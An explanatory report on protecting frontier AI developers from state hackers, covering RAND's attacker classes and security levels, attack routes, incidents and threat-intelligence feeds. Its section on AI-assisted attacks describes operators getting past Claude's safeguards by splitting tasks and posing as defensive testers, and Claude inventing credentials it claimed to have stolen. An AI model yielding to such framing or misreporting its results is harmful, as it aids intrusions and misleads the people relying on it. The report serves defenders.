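# Protecting AI Developers from State Hackers: Threat Intelligence and Air-Gapped Systems

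## What AI developers must protect, and from whom

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence models, which the industry calls frontier models. Training one takes vast amounts of data and computing power and produces a set of computer files. States with skilled intelligence services have good reason to steal or damage those files, and they can attack the company or any of its suppliers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study, names China and Russia as likely adversaries and notes that foreign hackers often get into high-security government systems too. Two defences against such attackers are threat intelligence, which helps a company recognise them, and air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks.

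### State hackers and ordinary criminals

Security specialists call this kind of opponent an advanced persistent threat, or APT. The usual definition, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an adversary with deep expertise and large resources that creates its own opportunities to attack through hacking, physical access or deception. It establishes a foothold inside an organisation's systems and extends it. It keeps doing this over a long period, changing its methods when defenders resist.

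Ordinary cybercriminals mostly want money and have little preference about whom they take it from. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, gives the example of SamSam, ransomware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. From 2015 to 2018, its operators exploited flaws dating from 2010–2012 and reportedly earned $5.9 million. An organisation that kept its software up to date had little to fear from flaws that old. An advanced persistent threat (APT), by contrast, has already chosen its victim. If the victim's software is up to date, the APT will look for a flaw that nobody has reported or an employee it can bribe. It also has time to keep looking, since most APTs, according to RAND, go on for years before anyone discovers them.

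The budgets are hard to compare because states don't publish theirs in full, but RAND collected some figures. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and one estimate for North Korea runs from $400 million to $800 million. A state may use an expensive tool, say a $500,000 exploit that takes over a Chrome browser, even on a target that wouldn't justify the full price. It has already paid for the tool and will use it on many targets, so one more attack costs it little.

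State hackers sometimes use criminals' tools or commit crimes for money. Google reports that Russian military intelligence has used malware from criminal communities in Ukraine, that Iranian groups deploy ransomware to raise funds while they spy, and that Chinese espionage groups often supplement their income with crime. North Korea uses state-backed groups to earn money directly for the regime. A developer that finds ransomware on its network can't conclude from that alone that the attacker is a criminal gang.

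### What there is to take

An intruder at an AI company could be after the model weights, the algorithmic insights behind them, the training data and other inputs, or the outputs.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they hold its abilities. They are unusual among trade secrets because they amount to one very large file that works for whoever holds it. A thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running it in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structural plan into which the numbers fit, but may be able to work it out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the restrictions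 or monitoring that the company applies to its customers, and the company cannot get the secret back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

The large size of model weights helps defenders. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise or dictate them, and a transfer that large is harder to hide. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason.

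Algorithmic insights have no such protection. These techniques and design know-how make models better or cheaper, and they are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable ideas are also small. Experts at the team's workshop thought that something like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

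Whether stolen weights or stolen insights are more valuable depends on who steals them. Weights give the thief a working model immediately, while insights help the thief build future models, but only with the chips, data and engineers to act on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. A state with a strong AI industry might well prefer the insights. A state without one would get more from the weights, though it could also sell or pass on insights it couldn't use.

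For training data and other inputs, tampering is often a bigger worry than theft. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a cross-industry task force, lists inputs among the assets to protect because an attacker could use them to poison a model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off later. It also lists outputs, because a rival can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Outputs are hard to protect because a company that sells access to its model has to give them to customers.

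### Theft, sabotage and lasting access

The NIST definition of an APT covers three aims: taking information out, undermining an organisation's work, and getting into position to do either later.

Theft is the most obvious threat to an AI developer, and it can go unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing stops working and nobody has an immediate reason to investigate.

Sabotage can be as crude as cutting a data centre's power. Attackers can also tamper with a model so that it still appears to work, and the company might then ship it to customers or use it in its own research. IAPS worries about sabotage of AI systems that support military projects or critical infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues add that if a rival is close to automating AI research, slowing it down may be worth nearly as much as catching up, which gives a state a motive for sabotage even if it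 has no use for anything it could steal.

Lasting access is harder to recognise, because the intruder may do nothing visible. The access that lets him read email this year could let him copy the next model when it finishes training, or disrupt the company during an international crisis. According to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. A defender who finds such an intruder often can't tell which of the aims he had, and the intruder may not have decided.

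RAND's work supplies most of the vocabulary in this field, but its 2024 report covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, not the poisoning of training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise concentrate on keeping insights secret. A company that meets one of RAND's security levels can therefore make a claim about theft. Many of the same measures would also help keep an attacker from altering a model, but the levels don't cover that threat.

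### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The classes describe operations rather than groups, so one intelligence service can run hundreds of OC4 operations and reserve OC5 operations for the few targets it cares about most.

| Attacker class | Roughly equivalent to | Typical examples | Matching security level |
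|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with sensitive access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
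| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

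The budgets for OC4 and OC5 operations leave out most of what makes these attackers dangerous. In OC5, about 1,000 experts work for years on a single operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, which covers only the operation itself. The state also provides infrastructure and access that it built up over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications. The OC4 budget is also incomplete, since $10 million for 100 people comes to $100,000 each for the year, not much more than a salary.

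The levels are cumulative. SL2 mostly requires applying good industry practice everywhere. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL5 also requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level. SL5 is also defined more tentatively than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one for which someone "could plausibly" make that claim.

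These are expert judgements, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, and scored how feasible each was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. It then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attacker class scored above 1. If a route scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4, for instance, the defence against it went into SL4. Eight of the 38 routes were feasible only for the top two classes. RAND adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation, mainly to add backup layers in case one failed.

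The procedure is orderly, but its inputs are expert opinions. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of their views rather than an average. The method didn't include building an SL4 system and having an OC4 team attack it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence can't settle this disagreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who counts only publicly known cases will underestimate the strongest attackers.

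Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same definitions in July 2026, but the examples for the lower classes may be out of date. An earlier RAND study had found that AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage in offensive cyber tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. RAND defines each class by what an operation is comparable to, so the scale itself can still be used, but a lone hacker with good agents might now belong a class higher than in 2024. The finding has much less bearing on OC5, where decades of access and human spies matter a lot.

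### Finding the attacker or removing the path

NIST defines *threat intelligence* as information about threats that analysts have gathered, interpreted and put in context to help people make decisions. It calls the raw material *threat information*, which includes technical traces of attacks, descriptions of how attackers operate, and security alerts.

An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. Data can cross the gap only if somebody carries it on physical media or sends it through a specially controlled gateway.

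Threat intelligence and air-gapping are different kinds of defence. As an example of threat intelligence, suppose a hacking group breaks into a chip supplier and investigators there identify the server it used for the attack. If an AI developer learns that server's address and later sees one of its own machines contacting it, the developer has found an intruder. This depends on somebody having caught the group before, and on the group reusing something recognisable. An advanced persistent threat (APT) adapts to avoid being recognised, and there may be no warning to share about a tool that nobody has seen.

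An air gap works without any knowledge of the attacker. If no connection leads from the internet to a server, nobody can break into it over the internet, even with a brand-new method. But attackers can still bribe an employee or tamper with a component before it is delivered, and RAND's list of attack vectors includes digital access to air-gapped networks. An air gap also doesn't reveal intruders who have crossed it, so the isolated network still needs some way to detect them.

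Isolation also protects some assets much better than others. It works well for weights, because they are bulky and most staff can work with a model without reading the whole file. It does far less to protect ideas that researchers remember. It also conflicts with the way AI companies earn money, because the common commercial uses of a frontier model require customers to reach it online. In 2024, RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

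## State operations against AI developers and their suppliers

A state that wants a frontier model can hack into the developer's network, deceive or recruit its employees, or go through a company that supplies it. RAND's list of 38 routes to model weights, grouped into nine categories, covers all three.

| Category | Number of routes | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using flaws for which a fix exists; using reported flaws that nobody has fully fixed; finding individual zero-days (flaws still unknown to the maker and to the security community); having zero-days available in bulk |
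| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff (social engineering); guessing or cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; widening access already gained |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; flaws in the code; secret material that undermines a protocol |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Mistakes in configuration; extra, less secure copies of sensitive data; less secure ways of logging in |
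| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Existing flaws in machine-learning software; deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain; prompts that cause code to run; model extraction; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Digital access to air-gapped networks; side channels such as leaked signals; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | Reaching sensitive systems directly; planting portable devices; reaching devices kept elsewhere; evading physical access controls; defeating hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover |
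| Supply chain | 3 | Services and equipment the company uses; code and infrastructure built into its software; vendors with access to its information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation has approved |

RAND found real examples of the vast majority of these routes. It also included some that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said had been used in secret cases. Some routes are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

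RAND's scores estimate the chance that one operation by the most capable attackers in a class could use a given route to get closer to the weights. Getting closer counts as success even if the attacker needs several more routes to steal them. A low score can still mean a serious risk if an attacker keeps trying, as a state that runs many operations a year can. If a route works one time in ten, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

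The experts agreed fairly well about the 15 routes in the first four categories, which are ordinary hacking. Their answers varied widely on the 18 routes that involve unusual access, physical access, suppliers or human agents. Most agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about the five AI-specific routes. As with the security levels, they disagreed most about the top two classes of attacker. The estimates are therefore weakest for the attackers and methods that most distinguish a state from a criminal gang.

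Attackers without state backing can use up to 30 of the 38 routes, so the method used in an intrusion seldom proves that a state was responsible. Investigators look at other clues, such as the servers an attacker used or the language of the operator's notes. Calling an attacker "Chinese-speaking" or "China-based" is a weaker claim than calling it "state-sponsored".

### China's share of attacks on technology companies

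CrowdStrike (2026), a US security software company, reported in June 2026 that groups linked to China were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions on technology companies from April 2025 to March 2026. TechInformed gave the full breakdown as 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia.

These are shares of the intrusions that CrowdStrike observed. Its technology sector includes makers of hardware, software and chips as well as IT consultancies, so a break-in at a consultancy counts as much as one at an AI developer. The percentages may also be based on few cases. A total of 41 intrusions (24, 9, 6 and 2) would produce all four, though so would some larger totals.

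The breakdown leaves out Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, because CrowdStrike thought its high level of activity would skew the data. The group accounted for 47% of all state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions in the sector, in which a person works inside the victim's systems rather than leaving malware to run by itself. If both figures count the same kind of intrusion, including the group would cut China's share to about 31% and raise North Korea's to about 59%. Famous Chollima mostly gets its people hired under false identities, so the ranking depends heavily on whether fraudulent employees should be counted with hackers.

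CrowdStrike claims in the title of its press release that China steals AI capabilities it can't build. In its blog post about the same report, the company is more cautious, calling AI capabilities "likely a high-value target" and basing this judgement on China's goal of technological self-sufficiency. CrowdStrike gains customers when businesses worry about Chinese hackers, and outsiders can't check its count, but it works inside its customers' networks and sees intrusions that never become public. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity".

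Criminals seeking money, rather than state hackers, carried out 65% of the hands-on intrusions at technology companies, and brokers advertised stolen access to 277 of these companies. A state may therefore be able to buy access to an AI developer or one of its suppliers.

### Phishing employees

Phishing, a common form of social engineering, means sending a message to trick someone into opening a file or giving up a password. Spear phishing targets specific people.

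In May 2024, the security company Proofpoint identified a spear-phishing campaign against fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organisation. The emails referred to an AI tool and carried SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan, which is malware that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. Proofpoint didn't consider the malware or the method sophisticated, but the attackers chose their recipients very precisely.

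SweetSpecter, the group behind the campaign, also targeted OpenAI. It emailed employees at their work and personal addresses, posing as ChatGPT users who needed help with an error. According to SC Media, opening the attachment displayed a list of errors while SugarGh0st started in the background. Personal addresses are useful to an attacker because the company's email filters don't cover them.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the attempts failed. OpenAI had begun investigating after a tip from what it called a credible source, whose own security team had seen the emails. It then found accounts on its own service that probably belonged to the same group. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes how the group used these accounts to research vulnerabilities, write code and support its phishing. Because the group was using the tools of a company it was trying to hack, OpenAI could monitor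 its activity.

The evidence for a state's involvement is moderate. OpenAI calls SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary" and relies on its source to link the group to the accounts. Proofpoint confirmed traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns but couldn't tie the emails to a specific state objective with high confidence. The targeting of a few AI specialists suggests a state, but an industrial spy might choose the same people.

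Attackers can also get credentials without deceiving anyone. In password spraying, they try a few common passwords on many accounts. CrowdStrike reports that Murky Panda, a group it links to China, used this technique against more than 340 mostly American organisations, with technology among the worst-affected sectors.

### Insiders and false job applicants

An employee already has some of the access that an outside hacker has to gain. RAND's experts disagreed about many routes of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

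The best-known case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. While he had ties to technology companies in China, he copied confidential files about the chips and computing systems Google uses for AI to a personal account. In January 2026, a US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Under US law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. The conviction is therefore much stronger evidence of the theft than any security company's report could be, but it doesn't show that a Chinese agency directed Ding. He took information about how to build and run AI systems, rather than a finished model.

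RAND lists placing people in jobs as a separate route of attack, and North Korea does this on a large scale. The group Famous Chollima uses AI to improve its applicants' false personas and sets up front companies in the United States. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Koreans had obtained remote IT work at more than 100 US companies, using stolen and fake identities and helpers in the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. The state's role is well supported here because the US government and private investigators both describe a scheme that pays the regime.

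These false employees mainly want money, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that they had also used their access to take proprietary and sensitive data. One who took a job at an AI developer for the salary could later follow an order to copy files. If he worked remotely, he would have a company laptop and a reason to be logged in, so much of what he did would look normal.

### Breaking in and staying

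Warp Panda, which CrowdStrike links to China, targets technology, legal and manufacturing firms in North America and tries to keep long-term access to their networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Warp Panda Targets North American Firms in Espionage Campaign*, the group often starts with an edge device, which sits between the company's network and the internet. It then moves to VMware vCenter, which administrators use to manage virtual machines, the software-based computers that share a physical server. Controlling vCenter can give the group access to many other systems.

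The group installs a backdoor called BRICKSTORM there, disguised as a normal vCenter process. The group also clears logs and alters file timestamps. It has created virtual machines that didn't appear in vCenter's register and shut them down after use. The malware survives a reboot and the deletion of its files, so deleting one suspicious file doesn't necessarily remove the intruder.

Attribution is firmer in this case than in SweetSpecter's. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory that attributed the use of BRICKSTORM to a Chinese state-sponsored actor. In the case CISA analysed, the attackers had access from at least April 2024 to at least 3 September 2025, about 17 months, in which time a developer could train and release a new model. In at least one other intrusion, Warp Panda read the emails of employees who worked on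 subjects of interest to the Chinese government, which suggests that it wanted more than access to the network.

Intruders can also cause harm without reaching the systems that hold the model. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. OpenAI reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual, and nobody has publicly attributed the breach to a state. The breach is still relevant to developers' planning because a state could get in the same way. RAND's list includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and a discussion forum can easily contain such copies.

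This kind of access also allows sabotage. RAND cites a 2010 press report that the hackers who broke into Google were able to alter source code. An intruder with that ability could insert a flaw and use it later, after the company had found and stopped the original break-in.

### Going through a supplier

Attackers can reach an AI developer through the equipment it buys, the outside code it installs and the firms it gives access to its information. RAND lists each of these as a separate route, and recent attacks on suppliers have used all three, though most victims were ordinary businesses and government agencies.

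F5 makes network equipment that nearly every Fortune 50 company reportedly uses. TechTarget's *News brief* describes how a state's hackers gained long-term access to F5's engineering systems and took source code, some customers' configuration details and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities. The vulnerability information is particularly valuable because hackers can use it to attack any customer that has the product before a fix is available, without having to find a zero-day themselves. F5 discovered the breach in August 2025 and announced it in October, but didn't disclose when it had begun. Researchers then counted more than 600,000 unpatched F5 devices on the internet. F5 blamed a state but didn't name it, and said it had found no evidence of tampering with its software.

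An attacker who compromises open-source code doesn't need to know who the final victim will be. Programmers build software from free packages that other people maintain, and their tools often download updates automatically. CrowdStrike reports that the North Korean group Stardust Chollima compromised Axios, a JavaScript package that programmers download 100 million times a week. Any system that downloaded the compromised version also downloaded the attacker's code. AI developers use a lot of open-source software, so an attack on a popular package could reach them even if the attacker was targeting someone else.

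It can be hard to tell whether these attacks come from states or criminals. Another campaign, Glassworm, put malicious code into 350 repositories on GitHub, where many programmers store their projects, and also spread through add-ons for code editors. Its operators used programmers' stolen credentials. CrowdStrike worked with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation to disrupt the operation in May 2026 but couldn't say who was behind it.

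An attacker who compromises a vendor with access to many customers' accounts can target all of those customers at once. In October 2026, hackers compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup and tried to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 customers. The security company Huntress found that they got into the systems of at least 162, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with China.

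Contractors create a similar problem for AI companies. In April 2026, press reports described unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. A company that restricts a powerful model to a few trusted users still depends on the security of everyone who works for those users. The incident is not evidence of a state operation, and using a model through a contractor's account doesn't give someone its weights.

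Chip makers and telecoms companies are targets as well. In October 2026, a group called Vapor Panda attacked US semiconductor companies, and CrowdStrike says the group also compromised telecoms providers in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. An intruder at a chip maker might copy designs or look for a weakness in hardware that an AI developer will later install. Access to a telecoms provider could help with eavesdropping, which is on RAND's list.

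The company that trains a model may use a data centre run by another company, whose staff and software can have access to the machines involved. If that operator manages virtual machines with vCenter, it has to defend against the method that Warp Panda used. Someone who can switch off the cooling or power can also stop a training run, even though those systems don't hold weights. RAND's SL3 already requires a company to secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

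### How AI reduces the labour in an attack

An intrusion used to take skilled people many hours of mapping the network, trying one way in after another, and reading through what they found. AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, can now do much of this work.

Anthropic published the first well-known case in November 2025. A group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and built the framework. To get around the model's safeguards, they split the work into separate tasks and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including looking for vulnerabilities,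 getting into systems, taking data and judging its value.

The law firm Paul, Weiss cites Anthropic's estimate that people spent at most 20 minutes on key phases in which Claude worked for several hours. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that no more than four intrusions succeeded. Claude also made things up, including credentials it claimed to have taken, so the operators had to check its work. Even so, an attacker who spends minutes instead of hours on each target can tolerate many failures.

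Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It based this on the digital infrastructure the hackers had used and on other clues that it didn't fully publish. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted at the time that no independent agency had confirmed the attribution, and quoted a Chinese embassy spokesperson who called it "unfounded speculation".

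By the autumn of 2026, hackers could download a ready-made tool for this kind of attack. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released Artex on GitHub in July, for authorised security testing. Artex is a harness, meaning software that connects a language model to hacking tools and keeps it working towards a goal. An operator writes the goal in ordinary language, and a planning agent divides it into tasks for other agents. The agents record what they learn in a shared store, and when one route fails, they try another. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating.

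Vapor Panda started using Artex nine days later. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, using a single Artex controller. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, but that figure includes intrusions in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a hacker working by hand enters up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500.

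Commands per hour is a crude measure, because an agent can waste hundreds of commands on a route that an experienced hacker would drop. Computing cost gives another indication. In a single intrusion, Artex's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost under $7,000 at the price RAND used in 2024 (less than half a cent per thousand tokens). This leaves out the model's output and the operator's wages, but Vapor Panda could have paid much less because it mostly used the Chinese model DeepSeek. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* suggests that the group may also have cut its costs by running models on its own hardware.

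AI agents also make old stolen data more useful. Vapor Panda's operator gave the agent a 2022 mail-server file from a Greek government body. The file contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. It then reached the internal network with another key, which the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024. Few intelligence services have enough people to search all their old stolen data for keys that still work, but agents could do it routinely. An AI developer that has had a breach therefore needs to replace every key the intruder might have copied, even if nobody has used any of them yet.

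People still direct these operations. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in with instructions in Chinese, at one point telling the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google analyst who had seen no evidence of hacking without human involvement. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* covers an alert of 30 November 2026, in which CISA said that tools like Artex increase attackers' speed and the number of organisations they can target, but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they look for.

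This partly helps defenders, because methods that detect an old technique should still detect it when an agent uses it. But defenders have less time to react. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* cites an FBI report that some Artex intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late. Attackers can also make many more attempts, and a route that works one time in ten becomes far more dangerous when each attempt takes almost no effort.

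In December 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex, an AI-powered tool, to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* quoted the Chinese embassy as saying that China "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities" and reported its objection to the use of cybersecurity to smear China. The extent of the breaches remained unclear, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. President Trump played them down, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." The reported victims were government agencies, but the same tool would work against an AI developer that had left known flaws unpatched.

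Artex also makes it harder to say who is responsible for an attack, because its presence on a network is weak evidence of who put it there. Researchers found more than 1,600 Artex consoles exposed on the internet in early November. South Korean police arrested seven suspected gang members over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and most of those attacks involved Artex. CrowdStrike thought that a separate series of attacks on South Korean banks was probably the work of an individual in China, not a confirmed state group.

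AI companies can also no longer see some of what attackers do. Anthropic could discover GTG-1002 and close its accounts because the group used Anthropic's own service. No provider monitors an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware. Artex can still connect to Claude and OpenAI's models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, partly because DeepSeek's cheapest ones had no visible safeguards against requests presented as security testing.

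### Thefts that nobody has noticed

No state is confirmed to have stolen frontier weights in any of these cases. RAND describes the unauthorized release of models from Meta and Mistral as leaks, not state operations. The documented attacks on AI developers include a failed phishing campaign, a case in which an insider took technical files, and a forum breach with no known link to a state. The more successful state operations targeted other technology companies and governments.

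A lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because attacks are more likely to become public if they failed, were easy to notice or passed through somebody else's systems. OpenAI learned of the SweetSpecter emails from an outside source, and BRICKSTORM's operators had access to one victim's systems for at least 17 months.

The record also comes largely from US companies and officials, who have little reason to publish their own side's operations. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, a total that became public when the newspaper reported it two years later.

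The better a developer is at detecting theft, the more reassuring it is to have detected none. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a state had copied a developer's weights, and that the developer would notice nine thefts out of ten. If it has noticed nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would notice only three out of ten, the chance is still about 7%. These numbers are invented, and no developer has published its real detection rate. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI still vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers. That precaution is sensible, but it leaves outsiders little way to tell whether a developer that reports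 no theft has failed to detect one.

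## How threat-intelligence feeds become detection

Whether a developer notices a break-in depends partly on what it knows about likely attackers. Companies get much of this knowledge from threat-intelligence feeds, which are machine-readable and regularly updated. These feeds consist mostly of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server the attackers used.

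### From a victim's logs to a developer's alert

Suppose again that hackers break into a chip supplier and later use the same server against an AI developer. The supplier's security tools will have recorded some of the first attack. One tool may have opened a suspicious attachment on an isolated machine to see what it did, while others logged traffic to the hackers' server. These records also contain the supplier's machine names and a huge amount of normal activity. An analyst has to find traces of the attack, work out what the hackers did and remove anything that could identify the supplier or its staff.

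Turning threat-intelligence feeds into detection is slow. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda et al., 2026) surveyed 18 people at five organisations who do it routinely, and found that the work was still largely manual. Seventeen of them named keeping sensitive information out of shared material as a challenge, and 13 named separating malicious traces from noise. Only three used language models. The team then gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed campaigns. The models separated malicious traces from harmless ones better than fixed rules did. But they found only a fraction of the indicators and struggled to support every claim from the evidence, so an analyst still had to check their work.

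The analyst then encodes the server's address in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) calls the de facto standard format. The current version, STIX 2, stores information as linked objects in a structured text file. An indicator object gives the pattern to look for, in this case traffic to the server, and the date from which it applies. Other objects can describe the malware or the hacking group, and relationship objects connect them to the indicator. These links give the recipient context that a bare address lacks. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains that a defender who knows an indicator's role in the attack and when it was last seen can decide whether to log, watch or block it.

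TAXII, a protocol that runs over the same encrypted connections as ordinary websites, carries the file to subscribers. A publisher can put STIX data in a TAXII collection, which subscribers' software checks for new entries, or push the data to subscribers through a TAXII channel.

The AI developer loads the file into a platform such as MISP, which is free software for storing, comparing and sharing threat intelligence. Among other things, the platform removes duplicates, which are common. Jin and colleagues found that about 38% of the STIX objects they collected duplicated others from the same provider. When two providers list the same server, the platform should keep both names on the merged entry, but it shouldn't necessarily count them as two confirmations, because one provider may have copied the other.

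The developer also scores each indicator by its source, age and context. Schlette (2020) distinguishes quality measures that software can calculate from those that need an expert's judgement. In *The "Big Beast to Tackle"*, a study based on 25 interviews, Geras and Schreck (2024) note that many organisations may struggle to assess quality systematically.

Scores usually fall with time. A developer might give the server's address 80 points out of 100 and subtract two a day, so that after 15 days it has 50 points and a match produces a log entry instead of an urgent alert. The right rate depends on the type of indicator. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) found feeds that kept addresses for 30 days and others that kept them for 90. Three feeds of servers that control malware still shared more than 40% of their entries with their own lists from two years earlier, while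 nearly all the feeds of hijacked computers shared none. A developer who used the same expiry period for every indicator would drop servers that attackers still use or keep addresses that now belong to somebody harmless.

The platform sends the remaining indicators to the systems that monitor the network, which check new traffic against them and can also search old logs. In the example, a log search shows that one of the developer's machines contacted the server three weeks ago, before anyone had published the server's address.

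A connection to a server listed in a feed produces an alert, but it doesn't confirm an intrusion. The server may be a hijacked machine that also hosts a legitimate website. An analyst checks which program made the connection, which account was running it and where else that account has logged in. The analyst may also hold off on blocking the server. Blocking stops the traffic, but it shows the intruder that somebody has noticed, and he may have another way in.

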